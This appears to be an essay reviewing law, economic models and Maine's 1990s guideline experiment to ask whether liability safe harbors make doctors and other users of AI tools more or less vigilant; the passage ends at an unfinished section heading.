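# Do Compliance Safe Harbors Make AI Users More Careful or Less?

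## What a compliance safe harbor is and how the law treats AI users now

A compliance safe harbor is a legal rule that reduces or removes a person's liability for harm if they show that they followed a stated protocol. Legislatures have tried such rules in medicine and other fields. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for a related protection for doctors who use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument over these rules is about how they affect behavior. An AI user is a person who acts on an AI system's output, such as a doctor, lawyer, or driver. Once the fear of a lawsuit is gone, that person might check the output more thoughtfully, or might stop checking and just follow the protocol.

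Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan. Her hospital's AI protocol requires her to run the image through a detection program, compare the program's marks with her own impression, and sign the report. The program marks nothing. She looks briefly, agrees, and signs. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumor that, looking back, is visible on the first scan. The patient sues. In most American courts, having followed the protocol would help the radiologist, but it would not end the case.

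### Negligence and the standard of care

The patient's claim is for negligence, which lawyers call malpractice when the defendant is a professional. He has to prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that her conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The standard of care is the level of care the law expects, and a jury judges her against it. Doctors and patients rarely dispute duty. They may dispute causation, since the eight months may not have changed the outcome, but the main dispute is usually over the standard of care.

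In ordinary accident law, following the usual practice of a trade is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios and lost their barges in a storm. Although few other tug owners had fitted radios, Judge Learned Hand found these owners at fault because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

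The law long treated doctors more favorably. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) recounts that twentieth-century legal scholars agreed the medical profession set its own standard through its customary practice. That privilege has been shrinking. By Peters's count, twelve US jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000, and nine more asked what a reasonable physician would have done. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "Restatements" of the common law often guide courts, approved its first Restatement of malpractice law. The Restatement defines reasonable care as what similar providers regard as competent, and a jury may sometimes find that common practice falls short of that. According to the journal abstract in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025),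 physicians should expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

Under section 6(b), which covers written guidelines, evidence that a doctor complied with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline may be enough to support a finding that she met the standard of care. Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, gives an example. A national task force recommends mammograms every two years for women at ordinary risk. A doctor follows that advice, and a patient is found to have advanced breast cancer 20 months after her last scan. The patient's expert testifies that annual scans are better. The doctor can get to a jury with the guideline alone, without hiring an expert, but the jury can still find against her because the guideline is "not conclusive." A patient whose only evidence is a rival guideline recommending annual scans, however,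 loses her claim. Hall reasons that several approaches are often acceptable, so departing from one of them proves little.

Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, call this a one-way "safe harbor" and urge courts to reject it. Hall, who helped draft the Restatement, answers that a rule the other side can rebut is not a safe harbor, and he seems right about the label. Stewart and Peck are more persuasive when they criticize the guidelines themselves. More than 350 organizations have issued nearly 3,000 of them, many conflict, and some look like attempts to protect their authors from lawsuits. The radiologist's protocol came from her own hospital, a potential defendant, so a court might well hesitate to call it authoritative.

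### From evidence to immunity

Lawmakers can give her compliance more weight than this. The usual forms of protection, from weakest to strongest, are evidence of care, a rebuttable presumption, an affirmative defense and immunity.

If compliance is only evidence of care, the jury weighs it along with everything else, including that the tumor was visible. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the radiologist took due care unless the patient proves otherwise, which he might still do by pointing to the visible tumor. With an affirmative defense, she must raise the defense and prove that she followed the protocol. If she succeeds, the claim fails, even if every juror thinks a careful radiologist would have seen the tumor. Maine tried this form in the 1990s for doctors who followed certain guidelines. Immunity protects her whether or not she took care in the case at hand, although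 legislatures often exclude reckless or deliberate harm.

This ranking may not always hold. A doctor with poor records might do better under a presumption, where the patient carries the burden, than under an affirmative defense that she cannot prove. The names can also be misleading. Alabama's supreme court treated the state's COVID-19 Immunity Act as an affirmative defense in January 2024, according to Health Law Weekly's *Alabama Supreme Court Holds State's COVID Immunity Statute Applies to Personal-Injury Lawsuit* (2024). The plaintiff had fallen while leaving a hospital after an infusion to treat COVID-19.

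The effect of any such rule on carefulness depends mainly on whether the patient can still argue that the protocol was wrong for him. The two weaker forms allow that argument, but an affirmative defense usually rules it out unless the protocol itself required the doctor to ask whether it suited the case.

It also matters whom the rule protects. The radiologist is the AI user, her hospital is the deployer (the organization that puts the system to use), and the company that built the program is the developer. A rule that protects the radiologist leaves the patient free to pursue the hospital and the developer, if he has a claim against them. Protecting the developer instead pushes his lawyers toward the radiologist and the hospital. People often argue about "an AI safe harbor" without saying whom it would protect. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a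 US government agency, collected public comments on AI accountability, only a small minority discussed safe harbors. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that some of them doubted that companies should be protected from liability for harms their AI systems cause, while a number wanted protection for researchers who test those systems.

### Who bears liability now

Without a special rule, a professional who relies on AI is responsible for the decision much as she would be with any other tool. There is little law beyond that principle. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries from AI or other software. Many of the 51 involved no AI, and courts did not seem to distinguish between AI and other software.

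In those decisions, each possible defendant faces a different kind of claim. To win against a physician, the patient must show that following the software, or departing from it, was unreasonable, which courts generally judge by what other specialists would have done. Hospitals have faced claims for poor upkeep, such as failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Developers are harder to hold liable because courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to something intangible, federal law blocks some claims over devices that regulators have cleared, and plaintiffs often have to identify a specific design flaw in a system they cannot inspect. Contracts can then change who pays, since a hospital can bargain for a clause that makes the developer cover errors in the output.

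The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, published on Justia, describes a case that shows how this works in practice. Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a family-medicine clinic in August 2015 because his father had recently died of a congenital heart defect and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. The clinic ran a licensed screening program of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to the developer, HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. His mother testified that at the follow-up visit, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart-muscle disease. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted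 the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

The court rejected the negligence claim that Sampson's widow brought against the developer, HeartWise, for several reasons. One was the company's license, which left final medical decisions to doctors. It made interpretation and diagnosis the clinic's job, and those were the failures she alleged. She had not alleged that HeartWise's staff entered the data wrongly or that its software used inaccurate protocols, and she had no evidence of either. She also had not pleaded bad design. And her complaint was about medical care, which falls under a malpractice statute that she conceded did not cover HeartWise. The court did, however, revive her claim that the company's advertising was fraudulent. Bettelheim repeats the short version of the case, that the developer escaped liability because of its license, which leaves out the court's other reasons and the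 revived fraud claim.

The court also revived the negligence claims against the doctors on procedural grounds, because the trial judge had dismissed them even though the doctors' motion never challenged them. So the opinion does not decide whether a doctor must question a "normal" result from software. Mello and Guha describe the case as going forward on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized the result, which makes it sound like a stronger precedent on that point than it is.

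*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's advice from 2026, cites the case as a sign that contract terms may work as a defense for developers, and recommends that they market AI tools as an adjunct to medical judgment. If this practice spreads, users will be formally responsible for judgments they may have little means of making.

### Errors a user cannot foresee

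Selbst (2020) addresses that last problem in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* and expects many injured people to lose their claims against AI users. Under negligence law, a person breaches the standard of care only if some achievable level of care would have prevented the harm. The claim therefore depends on whether the user could have known that the output was wrong.

Selbst separates AI that copies a human skill, such as recognizing a bus in a photograph, from AI that looks for patterns no human can see. Anyone can check the first kind, but a doctor who gets a surprising recommendation from the second has no principled basis for overruling it, because the tool is meant to go beyond her knowledge. Selbst argues that if it was reasonable to use the tool, a court cannot call it unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect. Doing so would turn negligence into strict liability,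 which means paying for harm regardless of fault.

Being able to inspect a model helps in some cases. Selbst discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthma patients notice breathing trouble early and get urgent treatment, but using it to decide who can wait for care would be dangerous. The researchers caught the problem because they had built the model so that people could inspect it, and because doctors know that asthma and pneumonia both affect breathing. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link.

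People are also bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment, and doctors who get too many software warnings learn to ignore them. A court could demand extraordinary attentiveness from anyone who uses such a tool, which would discourage its use, or accept that a reasonable person's mind wanders, which would leave more injuries uncompensated. Selbst thinks either position is defensible.

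The radiologist's error falls on the checkable side of Selbst's line because she could have seen the tumor herself. If the program had instead produced a cancer-risk score from faint textures in the tissue, she would already have a good defense without a safe harbor. So if Selbst is right, a safe harbor adds little protection for errors that nobody could catch, and its main legal effect is to protect users from liability for errors that a check would have caught. But doctors respond to the liability they fear, and with so few decided cases they have no particular reason to feel safe.

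### Vigilance, deference and the two predictions

Vigilance here means effort spent on noticing when an AI output, or the protocol itself, is wrong for the case at hand. The Alabama case involved both parts of this definition. Nobody read the ultrasound film, and nobody seems to have asked whether the program suited the patient. The widow's cardiology expert testified that the program was built for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old man through it. The clinic ran the full battery of tests, so a safe harbor that required only that would have covered it.

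Mechanical deference, the opposite of vigilance, means following an output or a protocol without checking whether it fits. It can result from fatigue or from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Users may also reasonably defer because the law makes it the safest choice for them, and a safe harbor would most directly affect this cause.

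Fear of liability distorts care too. Defensive medicine means ordering or avoiding care mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A patient may get a biopsy of a spot that the radiologist believes is harmless, because an AI program flagged it and ignoring the flag could be used against the doctor in court. A surgeon may turn away high-risk patients, or a hospital may refuse a useful AI tool because its lawyers worry about liability.

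Supporters of safe harbors predict that protection would free AI users to exercise judgment. A radiologist who no longer worried about being sued could skip an unnecessary biopsy, overrule the program when she has good reason, and spend the time on scans that need it. This requires a rule that still protects her when she departs from the AI's advice, because a rule that protects her only when she agrees with the program gives her a new reason to agree.

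Critics predict that the protocol would become a substitute for judgment. Once following the steps is a complete defense to a lawsuit, checking further takes time and brings no legal benefit. There is weak evidence of this from when custom protected doctors. University physicians often complained to Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited treatments than to leave it. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns custom, which nobody wrote down or designed, whereas a protocol's drafters can make checking one of its steps.

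The two camps disagree mostly about how the threat of a lawsuit affects radiologists now. If it makes them examine scans more closely, removing it would make them less careful, but much less would be lost if it mostly leads to unnecessary biopsies and padded records.

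## What economic models predict about care under a safe harbor

Economists who study accident law usually assume that a potential defendant weighs the effort of being careful against the liability she expects if something goes wrong. In the simplest model, an AI user decides whether to follow the protocol, which leaves a record that a court can see, and whether to be vigilant, which mostly leaves no trace. She picks the combination that minimizes the total of her effort and expected liability. Real doctors and lawyers also have professional motives, and many carry insurance, and both facts change the predictions a good deal. But even this simple model shows why the wording of a safe harbor matters so much.

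### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool errs in 2% of cases. The user can check its output, which takes $15 worth of her time and catches 70% of the errors. An error that slips through does $50,000 of harm. She expects to bear 5% of that harm herself, since some injured people never sue, some lose, and insurance pays much of the rest. Courts cannot see whether she checked, so her share is 5% either way. These numbers are made up.

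If she never checks, the expected harm is $1,000 per case, and she bears $50 of it. If she checks, the expected harm falls to $300 and her share to $15. Checking therefore prevents $700 of harm and saves her $35 in liability. The check costs her $15, so she does it.

Now a legislature grants full protection to any user who clicks a box confirming that she reviewed the output. The click takes $1 worth of time. She clicks and stops checking, because a check no longer saves her anything, even though it would still spare patients $700 of harm.

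The legislature could instead protect a user only if she can prove that she checked. If she can prove it, she avoids the whole $50 of expected liability, including the $15 for errors that checking misses. This gives her more reason to check than she would have without a safe harbor.

The table gives her expected cost per case, counting effort and liability, for each choice. The lower rows repeat the calculation for users who expect to bear less of the harm.

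| Share of harm the user bears | No check, no protection | Check, no protection | $1 click, full protection | Proven check, full protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $30 | $1 | $15 |
| 2% | $20 | $21 | $1 | $15 |
| 1% | $10 | $18 | $1 | $15 |

At a 2% share, a check costs her $15 but saves her only $14 in liability under ordinary law, so she skips it. Under the stricter safe harbor, a proven check saves her $20, so she does it. At 1%, the savings fall to $7 and $10, so she skips the check under both rules. Under the click rule, she doesn't check in any row.

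The stricter rule changes her behavior only when her share of the harm is between 1.5% and about 2.1%. Above that range she would check anyway, so the safe harbor only relieves her of liability for the errors she missed. Below it she doesn't check under either rule. The advantage at a 2% share also disappears if documenting the check costs more than $5. The click rule, by contrast, does damage at every share above 2.1%. On these numbers, the potential harm from a badly designed safe harbor is greater than the potential benefit of a good one.

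Partial protection is much less dangerous. Suppose the click only halves her expected liability, as a rebuttable presumption might. At a 5% share, checking still saves her $17.50, so she keeps checking. She stops only when the click removes more than about 57% of her liability. The choice between a presumption and an affirmative defense could therefore determine whether she looks at the scan.

The proven-check rule also resembles the textbook account of negligence, in which courts know how careful the defendant was and she pays nothing if she took due care. A court that could see the check and counted it as due care would already give her the full $50 saving. The safe harbor improves on ordinary law only because courts see so little of what users do.

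### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Courts do see some evidence, such as the records and the scan itself, and the user has to guess how a jury will judge it. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), written at the US Federal Trade Commission, Craswell and Calfee worked out how that guessing affects care. They published a journal article on the same problem, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, in 1986.

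In the model, a defendant chooses a level of carelessness, x. More carelessness brings her benefits B(x), such as saved time, and causes harm L(x) to other people. The best level for society is the one where a little more carelessness would benefit her exactly as much as it would harm others. If courts set the legal limit at that level and she knows it, she will be exactly as careless as the limit allows.

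Under an uncertain standard she knows only F(x), the probability that a court will hold her liable at each level of carelessness. Her expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x). To find out whether she would drift away from the best level, Craswell and Calfee calculated how that payoff changes there:

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

Here L′ is the extra harm from a little more carelessness, and F′ is the extra chance of being held liable. The first term is always positive and reflects her incentive to be too careless, since she may not be held liable. The second term has the opposite effect, because a little more care lowers her chance of having to pay for the whole loss. If the second term is larger, she takes more care than is worthwhile.

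Either term can be larger, even when courts are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Too little care is most likely where the best level of care would remove nearly all of the risk. Risk aversion pushes toward too much care, and a doctor who dreads a trial is presumably very risk-averse. If defendants had to pay only for the extra harm that their carelessness caused, the second term would be zero and uncertainty could only make them less careful.

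This is a fair account of how defensive medicine could arise. A test or a note that lowers the chance of losing in court can even displace useful care. Suppose the user with the 5% share can add a note to the file that takes $3 worth of time, prevents no errors, and cuts her share to 2%. Her total cost is $23 with the note alone and $24 with both the note and the check, so she writes the note and stops checking, even without a safe harbor.

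A safe harbor could stop some of this waste, as its supporters predict. I think this is the best economic argument for safe harbors, and it is a good one as long as the protocol describes the right amount of care. But Craswell and Calfee show that where uncertainty makes defendants too careful, courts could instead correct the problem by awarding less than full damages. That would make the doctor less overcautious without making any protocol a complete defense.

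### One protocol for patients who differ

The right amount of care varies from patient to patient, but whoever writes the protocol has to do so in advance. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) examines a closely related problem, in which parties differ in how much harm they could do. Each party knows its own potential for harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across the population, so it has to impose the same standard on everyone. Its best option is to require the care that suits the average party. Riskier parties then take too little care and safer ones take too much.

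Liability lets each party adjust its care to its own risk, but in this model it gives too little incentive to take care, because a party that causes harm might never be sued or might not have enough money to pay. Each party therefore minimizes the cost of care plus its expected liability, which is the chance of an accident times the chance of a suit times the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller.

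Shavell found that using regulation and liability together is usually best. Everyone has to meet the regulatory standard, and riskier parties exceed it because they are still liable. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, which spares safer parties some unnecessary expense.

A safe harbor breaks up this combination because it removes the legal reason to exceed the standard. This is a problem even if the safe harbor requires a proven check. For example, say an uncaught error would do a patient $500,000 of harm, and a second reading costs the user $60 and catches half of the errors that the first check missed. The second reading would prevent $1,500 of expected harm. Under ordinary liability, if the user bears 5% of the harm, the second reading saves her $75, so she does it. Under a safe harbor that requires only one proven check, it saves her nothing,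 so she has no financial reason to do it.

There are two exceptions to Shavell's result. If parties are certain to face suit and can always pay, liability works perfectly on its own and the standard is unnecessary. If liability is weak enough, nobody goes beyond the standard anyway, and then it adds nothing to regulation. The second case is the more interesting one here, since it is roughly where a safe harbor would be harmless. In the worked example, a user with a 1% share isn't checking to begin with, so giving her the click rule loses no vigilance. (Injured patients would still lose whatever compensation she might have paid them.)

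Insurance could put many professionals in this position. An insured doctor escapes part of the cost because her insurer pays it, whereas Shavell's parties escape it because they may be too poor to pay. She still bears the time and stress of the lawsuit, the damage to her reputation, and any increase in her premium. If claims barely raise her premium, her share of the financial harm may be close to zero, though she may dread the lawsuit far more than the money alone would justify. Insurers could restore some of the incentive by charging less to users who check. With a 1% share of the harm, the user in the example would check under the stricter safe harbor if each proven check earned a discount of a little more than $5.

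A trial can also bring out facts that a protocol can't contain. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Shavell points out that courts examine conduct only after someone has been harmed, while regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been. Because courts look at fewer cases, they can examine each one in more detail. A jury can hear that this patient was a smoker with a persistent cough and that the radiologist spent nine seconds on his scan. That evidence is irrelevant under a safe harbor that requires only that she run the program and sign the report.

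### Rewarding the step that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic reference on paying people for what one can measure. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that appear on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents' reasoning is sound under fairly simple assumptions.

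Their starkest example is a home remodeling contract. The builder divides his limited attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. If he neglects the second kind of work entirely, the job is worthless to her. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk, because any bonus would draw his attention away from the work she can't measure.

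The result depends on the two tasks competing with each other. In the more general version, the best reward for the measured task rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ describes how much harder the unmeasured task becomes when the employee does more of the measured one, and C₂₂ describes how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as she does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller than it would be for the measured task alone. The employer may even be right to discourage the measured task. The reward should be larger if doing one task makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative.

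Protocol steps can make vigilance harder or easier. Filling in a long form after reading a scan takes time the radiologist could have spent examining the scan. Writing down her own impression before she sees the program's marks probably makes it easier to compare the two. A safe harbor that rewards recording that impression first might increase vigilance, even though courts can't observe vigilance directly.

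The $1 click differs from the simple teacher problem because it takes almost no time away from anything else. The user stops checking because protection removes the liability that made checking worthwhile, and shortening the protocol doesn't restore that liability. A user who cares only about her own costs will take any shortcut to full protection that costs less than the $30 she pays when she checks without protection.

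Few professionals are that selfish. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it for a fixed wage. Within that range, a worker doesn't mind how she divides her effort, so she divides it however her employer prefers. If doctors are like this, removing legal pressure altogether might produce quite thoughtful care, roughly as supporters of safe harbors predict. The danger for such a doctor is a long protocol that uses up the effort she would have given freely.

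The prediction that the user will stop checking after the click fails if she cares even a little about harm to her patient, apart from any liability. A check costs $15 and prevents $700 of expected harm, so she will keep checking as long as she values a dollar of harm to the patient at more than about two cents. Nearly every doctor must care more than that. So if users do stop checking under a safe harbor, I doubt that indifference to patients will be the main reason.

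A more likely reason is that they don't think the check is worth much. A doctor who counts each dollar of harm to her patient as ten cents values a check at $70 if she knows that the AI errs once in 50 cases. If she thinks it errs once in 500, she values the check at $7 and skips it without guilt.

### Users who trust the AI too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models this kind of mistake. A developer with no competitors chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge for it. A user decides whether to buy the AI's prediction, and then how much "judgment effort" to put in. If a bad decision harms a third party, the law divides liability between the user and the developer in a fixed proportion. Neither can escape liability by showing that they were careful, because nobody else can observe the user's effort.

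In the medical version, the AI predicts whether the patient has a disease, and the user's effort may reveal whether this patient would benefit from the treatment if he has it. The user treats when the AI predicts disease, unless she has learned that the treatment would be useless. The user's check is narrower than the radiologist's, because effort can't show her that the AI's diagnosis is wrong. It corresponds to the other half of vigilance, asking whether the output suits the particular patient. It can still prevent harm when the diagnosis is wrong, because a doctor who finds that the treatment would be pointless doesn't give it.

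The user's reason to make a little more effort is the product of four things:

her share of the liability × the chance she thinks the AI is wrong × the chance that the treatment would be useless even if the AI were right × the harm from treating wrongly

A user with no bias knows the AI's true accuracy. If she also bears all of the liability, her benefit from taking care equals society's, so she takes the right amount. The developer also has the right incentive to improve accuracy, even though it bears no liability, because a more accurate AI lowers the user's expected liability and she will pay more for it. Making an unbiased user fully liable is therefore best, provided she can pay for the harm in full and the price of the AI reflects everything she expects to lose.

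Automation bias, here meaning that the user overestimates the AI's accuracy, weakens her incentive to take care, and a small overestimate weakens it most when the AI is very reliable. If the AI is right 98% of the time and she believes it is right 99% of the time, she sees half of the true risk, so her incentive falls by half. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the same one-point overestimate reduces her incentive by only a twentieth.

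The developer can also exploit the user's mistake. Suppose each real improvement in accuracy raises her opinion of the AI by more than it should. She will overpay for improvements, so the developer will make the AI more accurate than is worth the cost. If the law moves some liability to the developer, the developer has to take account of the AI's true error rate and of users slacking off as the AI improves. It then chooses a somewhat lower accuracy, and the user makes more effort because her tool is less reliable.

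But she also bears less of the liability, which reduces her effort. Sharing liability raises her effort only if the lower accuracy has a stronger effect than her smaller share. If improvements raise her opinion of the AI by less than they should, it is unclear even whether accuracy rises or falls.

I would not build a policy on this result. It does show that full user liability isn't always best, but the extra vigilance comes from selling people a worse product. The result also depends on how users' beliefs about accuracy change with actual accuracy, which nobody is likely to know for a given tool. And Obidzinski and Oytana leave out professional motives. Their user cares about her effort, the price and her liability, and the law can influence her only through liability.

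Sharing liability reduces the user's part of it, but a full safe harbor reduces her part to zero, and in this model a user with no liability makes no effort, however good or bad the AI is. In the model, any liability the user no longer bears passes to the developer, but American courts have been reluctant to hold developers liable for software. A safe harbor that protected users without increasing developers' liability would reduce total liability.

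The protocol itself could help biased users somewhat. In an extension of his model, Shavell supposes that the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties don't. A required standard can then make up for people's underestimate of the danger, which liability does badly because people respond only to the danger they see. A hospital that has measured how often its AI misses tumors knows more about that risk than a radiologist who has rarely seen it make a mistake, so it could require a check she would have thought unnecessary. A safe harbor conditioned on that check gives her a reason to comply, although a user who badly underestimates the risk will also undervalue the protection. At a 5% share, the user in the worked example ignores even the stricter safe harbor if she believes the AI errs in fewer than 0.6% of cases.

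### When the developer responds to doctors' fears

Liability can also affect whether doctors use AI at all, which in turn can affect how good the AI is. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) studied this in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, using a model based on a 2024 federal rule. The rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms.

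In the model, a firm designs an AI for two groups of patients. Improving accuracy is more expensive for the disadvantaged group, perhaps because there is less data about them. A doctor starts with her own opinion about which of two treatments is right, then decides whether to consult the AI. She faces liability if the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and she follows a wrong recommendation for one of those patients. The firm faces no liability and earns a fee each time she uses the AI.

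The doctor consults the AI only when she is unsure enough for its answer to change her mind. As an illustration, suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to the patient, consulting the AI has a net cost of 5, and the AI is 90% accurate for the disadvantaged group. With no liability, the doctor consults it whenever she puts the chance that the first treatment is right between 15% and 85%. If she also faces liability equivalent to 100 for following a wrong recommendation, the range shrinks to between 25% and 75%. Patients in the disadvantaged group for whom her estimate is between 15% and 25% or between 75% and 85% then lose the benefit of the AI, even though the rule was supposed to protect that group.

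The firm loses fees when this happens, so it has a reason to improve the AI. If it raised the AI's accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 95%, the doctor's range would return to between 15% and 85%, even with the liability still in place. Luan and colleagues found that as liability increases, use of the AI can fall at first, when the doctor's avoidance has the larger effect, and then rise, when the firm's improvements do. If liability is high enough, the firm switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. It then no longer faces the liability, because only unequal accuracy triggers it in the model.

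How use changes with liability depends on the fee the firm earns per use. If the fee is too low, improving the AI for the disadvantaged group isn't profitable, and use keeps falling until the firm changes its design or gives up on those patients. If the fee is high, the firm responds so strongly that use rises with liability from the start. Use falls and then rises only when the fee is in between.

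The doctor's motives matter as much as the firm's. She cares about her patient, but she also gives some weight to her own income and liability, and she is paid each time she uses the AI. If she cared only about the patient, she would ignore liability and none of these effects would occur. With mixed motives, she may use the AI too much when liability is low, because of the payment, and too little when liability is intermediate. She may use it too much again once the firm has equalized accuracy and only the payment is left to influence her. More use is therefore not always better for patients, and in some versions of the model, requiring equal accuracy makes both groups worse off.

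Luan and colleagues deliberately exclude malpractice from their model. Their doctor never checks anything and always follows the AI once she has consulted it, since paying for an answer and then ignoring it would be a waste. They leave her diagnostic effort to future work, noting that heavier reliance on AI might reduce it. Their results therefore describe how often a doctor consults the AI, and can't show how carefully she reads its answers.

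The link between the doctor's liability and the firm's design probably carries over to malpractice, since a doctor who fears being sued over a tool's mistakes has a reason to avoid the tool. A safe harbor would make her more willing to use it but also less choosy, and a developer whose customers no longer worry about the tool's errors has less reason to fix them.

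## Trials and claims studies of guideline safe harbors in medicine

A safe harbor can change a doctor's behavior only if she knows about it, believes it will protect her, and treats enough patients it covers. The economic models assume all three conditions. In the 1990s several American states tried safe harbors that protected doctors who followed written treatment guidelines. Maine's program is the best known, and the only one with detailed published findings about its effect on medical care.

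### Maine's bargain with its doctors

Maine's legislature created the Medical Liability Demonstration Project in 1990 as part of a plan to reduce health care costs and help low-income people get care. *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a General Accounting Office report to two US senators, traces the idea to an informal meeting between the Maine Medical Association and the state employees' union. The law's backers believed that doctors were ordering unnecessary tests for fear of lawsuits and would not stop unless the law protected them.

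The law first covered anesthesiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynecology. The legislature added radiology in 1991, while the state's cardiologists decided not to take part. In each specialty, a committee made up of two-thirds doctors chose the guidelines, mostly from those of national medical societies. GAO reports 20 guidelines in total, although its own list has 19 entries. *Medical Malpractice*, a review by Mello and Kachalia (2016) for the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), reports 22.

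From January 1, 1992, the guidelines had the force of state law. A participating doctor sued by a patient could plead compliance with a guideline as an affirmative defense, and the guideline could establish the standard of care without an expert witness.

Some of the guidelines specified when doctors could do less. One listed the tests patients needed before surgery, based on age, sex and health. For example, a healthy man in his forties needed a recent electrocardiogram before general anesthesia, but a healthy woman of the same age did not. Another guideline covered when to X-ray an injured patient's neck.

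GAO illustrates the dilemma behind such rules with a study of 1,500 skull X-rays. If doctors had ordered X-rays only for patients with at least one symptom on a list, they would have avoided 435 X-rays and missed one fracture. A doctor might think this a good trade for patients as a group and still be afraid to make it, because the patient with the missed fracture could sue. A safe harbor is most appealing in cases like this, where everyone knows the protocol will occasionally be wrong but more testing isn't worth the cost.

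Under Maine's law, a patient could not use a doctor's failure to follow a guideline as evidence of negligence unless the doctor had introduced the guideline first. A representative of the state's trial lawyers complained to GAO that the law would deny people compensation in Maine for injuries that were compensable in New York.

Although this rule was one-sided, it left doctors some room for judgment. A doctor who departed from a guideline because it didn't suit her patient lost the new defense, but her legal position was otherwise the same as before 1992. If patients could have used the departure against her, she would have had a stronger reason to follow the guideline even when she thought it was wrong.

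The anesthesiology guidelines allowed even more discretion. They stated that following them might be medically inappropriate in extenuating circumstances, in which case the anesthesiologist had to record the circumstances and the care she gave instead. An anesthesiologist who did this was arguably still complying with the guidelines, so she might have kept her protection.

### A popular defense that almost nobody used

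The project could start in a specialty only if at least half of its doctors signed up. According to GAO, 59 of 69 radiologists and 111 of 121 emergency physicians joined, and the participation rates in the other two specialties fell between those two. Mello and Kachalia report lower figures, from 58% in anesthesiology to 90% in obstetrics and gynecology. They also say only about 100 doctors practiced in the four specialties, which must be too low, since GAO counted 190 in radiology and emergency medicine alone.

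Doctors joined despite a warning from Medical Mutual, a leading malpractice insurer in the state. It sent them the opinions of several defense lawyers, one of whom predicted "check-list litigation (and perhaps check-list medicine)." The lawyer wanted courts to consider whether the doctor had practiced acceptable medicine in all the circumstances, rather than base liability on a missed checklist item. Some doctors who did not join objected to "cookbook medicine," while others expected too much paperwork or feared that the guidelines would eventually be used against them.

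Few of the doctors who joined seem to have done so for the legal protection. In a survey soon after the project began, 13% gave a lower risk of malpractice suits as their reason. About as many said that the guidelines were reasonable and wouldn't change how they practiced (15%), or that the project was an interesting experiment (12%).

By September 1993, GAO could find no example of a guideline affecting a malpractice case. Mello and Kachalia found that, five years into the project, a participating doctor had invoked a guideline as a defense in one reported claim. The law was no longer in effect by the end of the decade.

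The main reason was probably the project's small scope. The guidelines covered an estimated 3% to 4% of medical practice in Maine, and an individual doctor rarely faces a claim of any kind. Bovbjerg and Berenson (2012), in *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice “Safe Harbors”*, also describe many of the guidelines as vague and full of exceptions, which made them weaker legal defenses. Mello and Kachalia add that critics blamed the project's disappointing results partly on outdated guidelines.

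Maine's court procedure may have been another obstacle. Malpractice claims had to go to a screening panel before trial, and if the panel unanimously found against the patient, the doctor could use that finding in court. The lawyers GAO interviewed thought the guidelines would matter most at the panel stage, because a patient who lost there would probably give up.

Begel was much less hopeful in *Maine Physician Practice Guidelines*, a law review article written before the defense had been tested. She argued that the legislature had designed the defense without considering the panels, so doctors would still have to go through most of the long process it was supposed to spare them. She also thought the law might be unconstitutional, because it could deny patients a jury trial and kept them from using the guidelines as evidence. Only one use of the defense was reported, so the courts had little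 chance to settle these questions.

### What changed in Maine's delivery rooms

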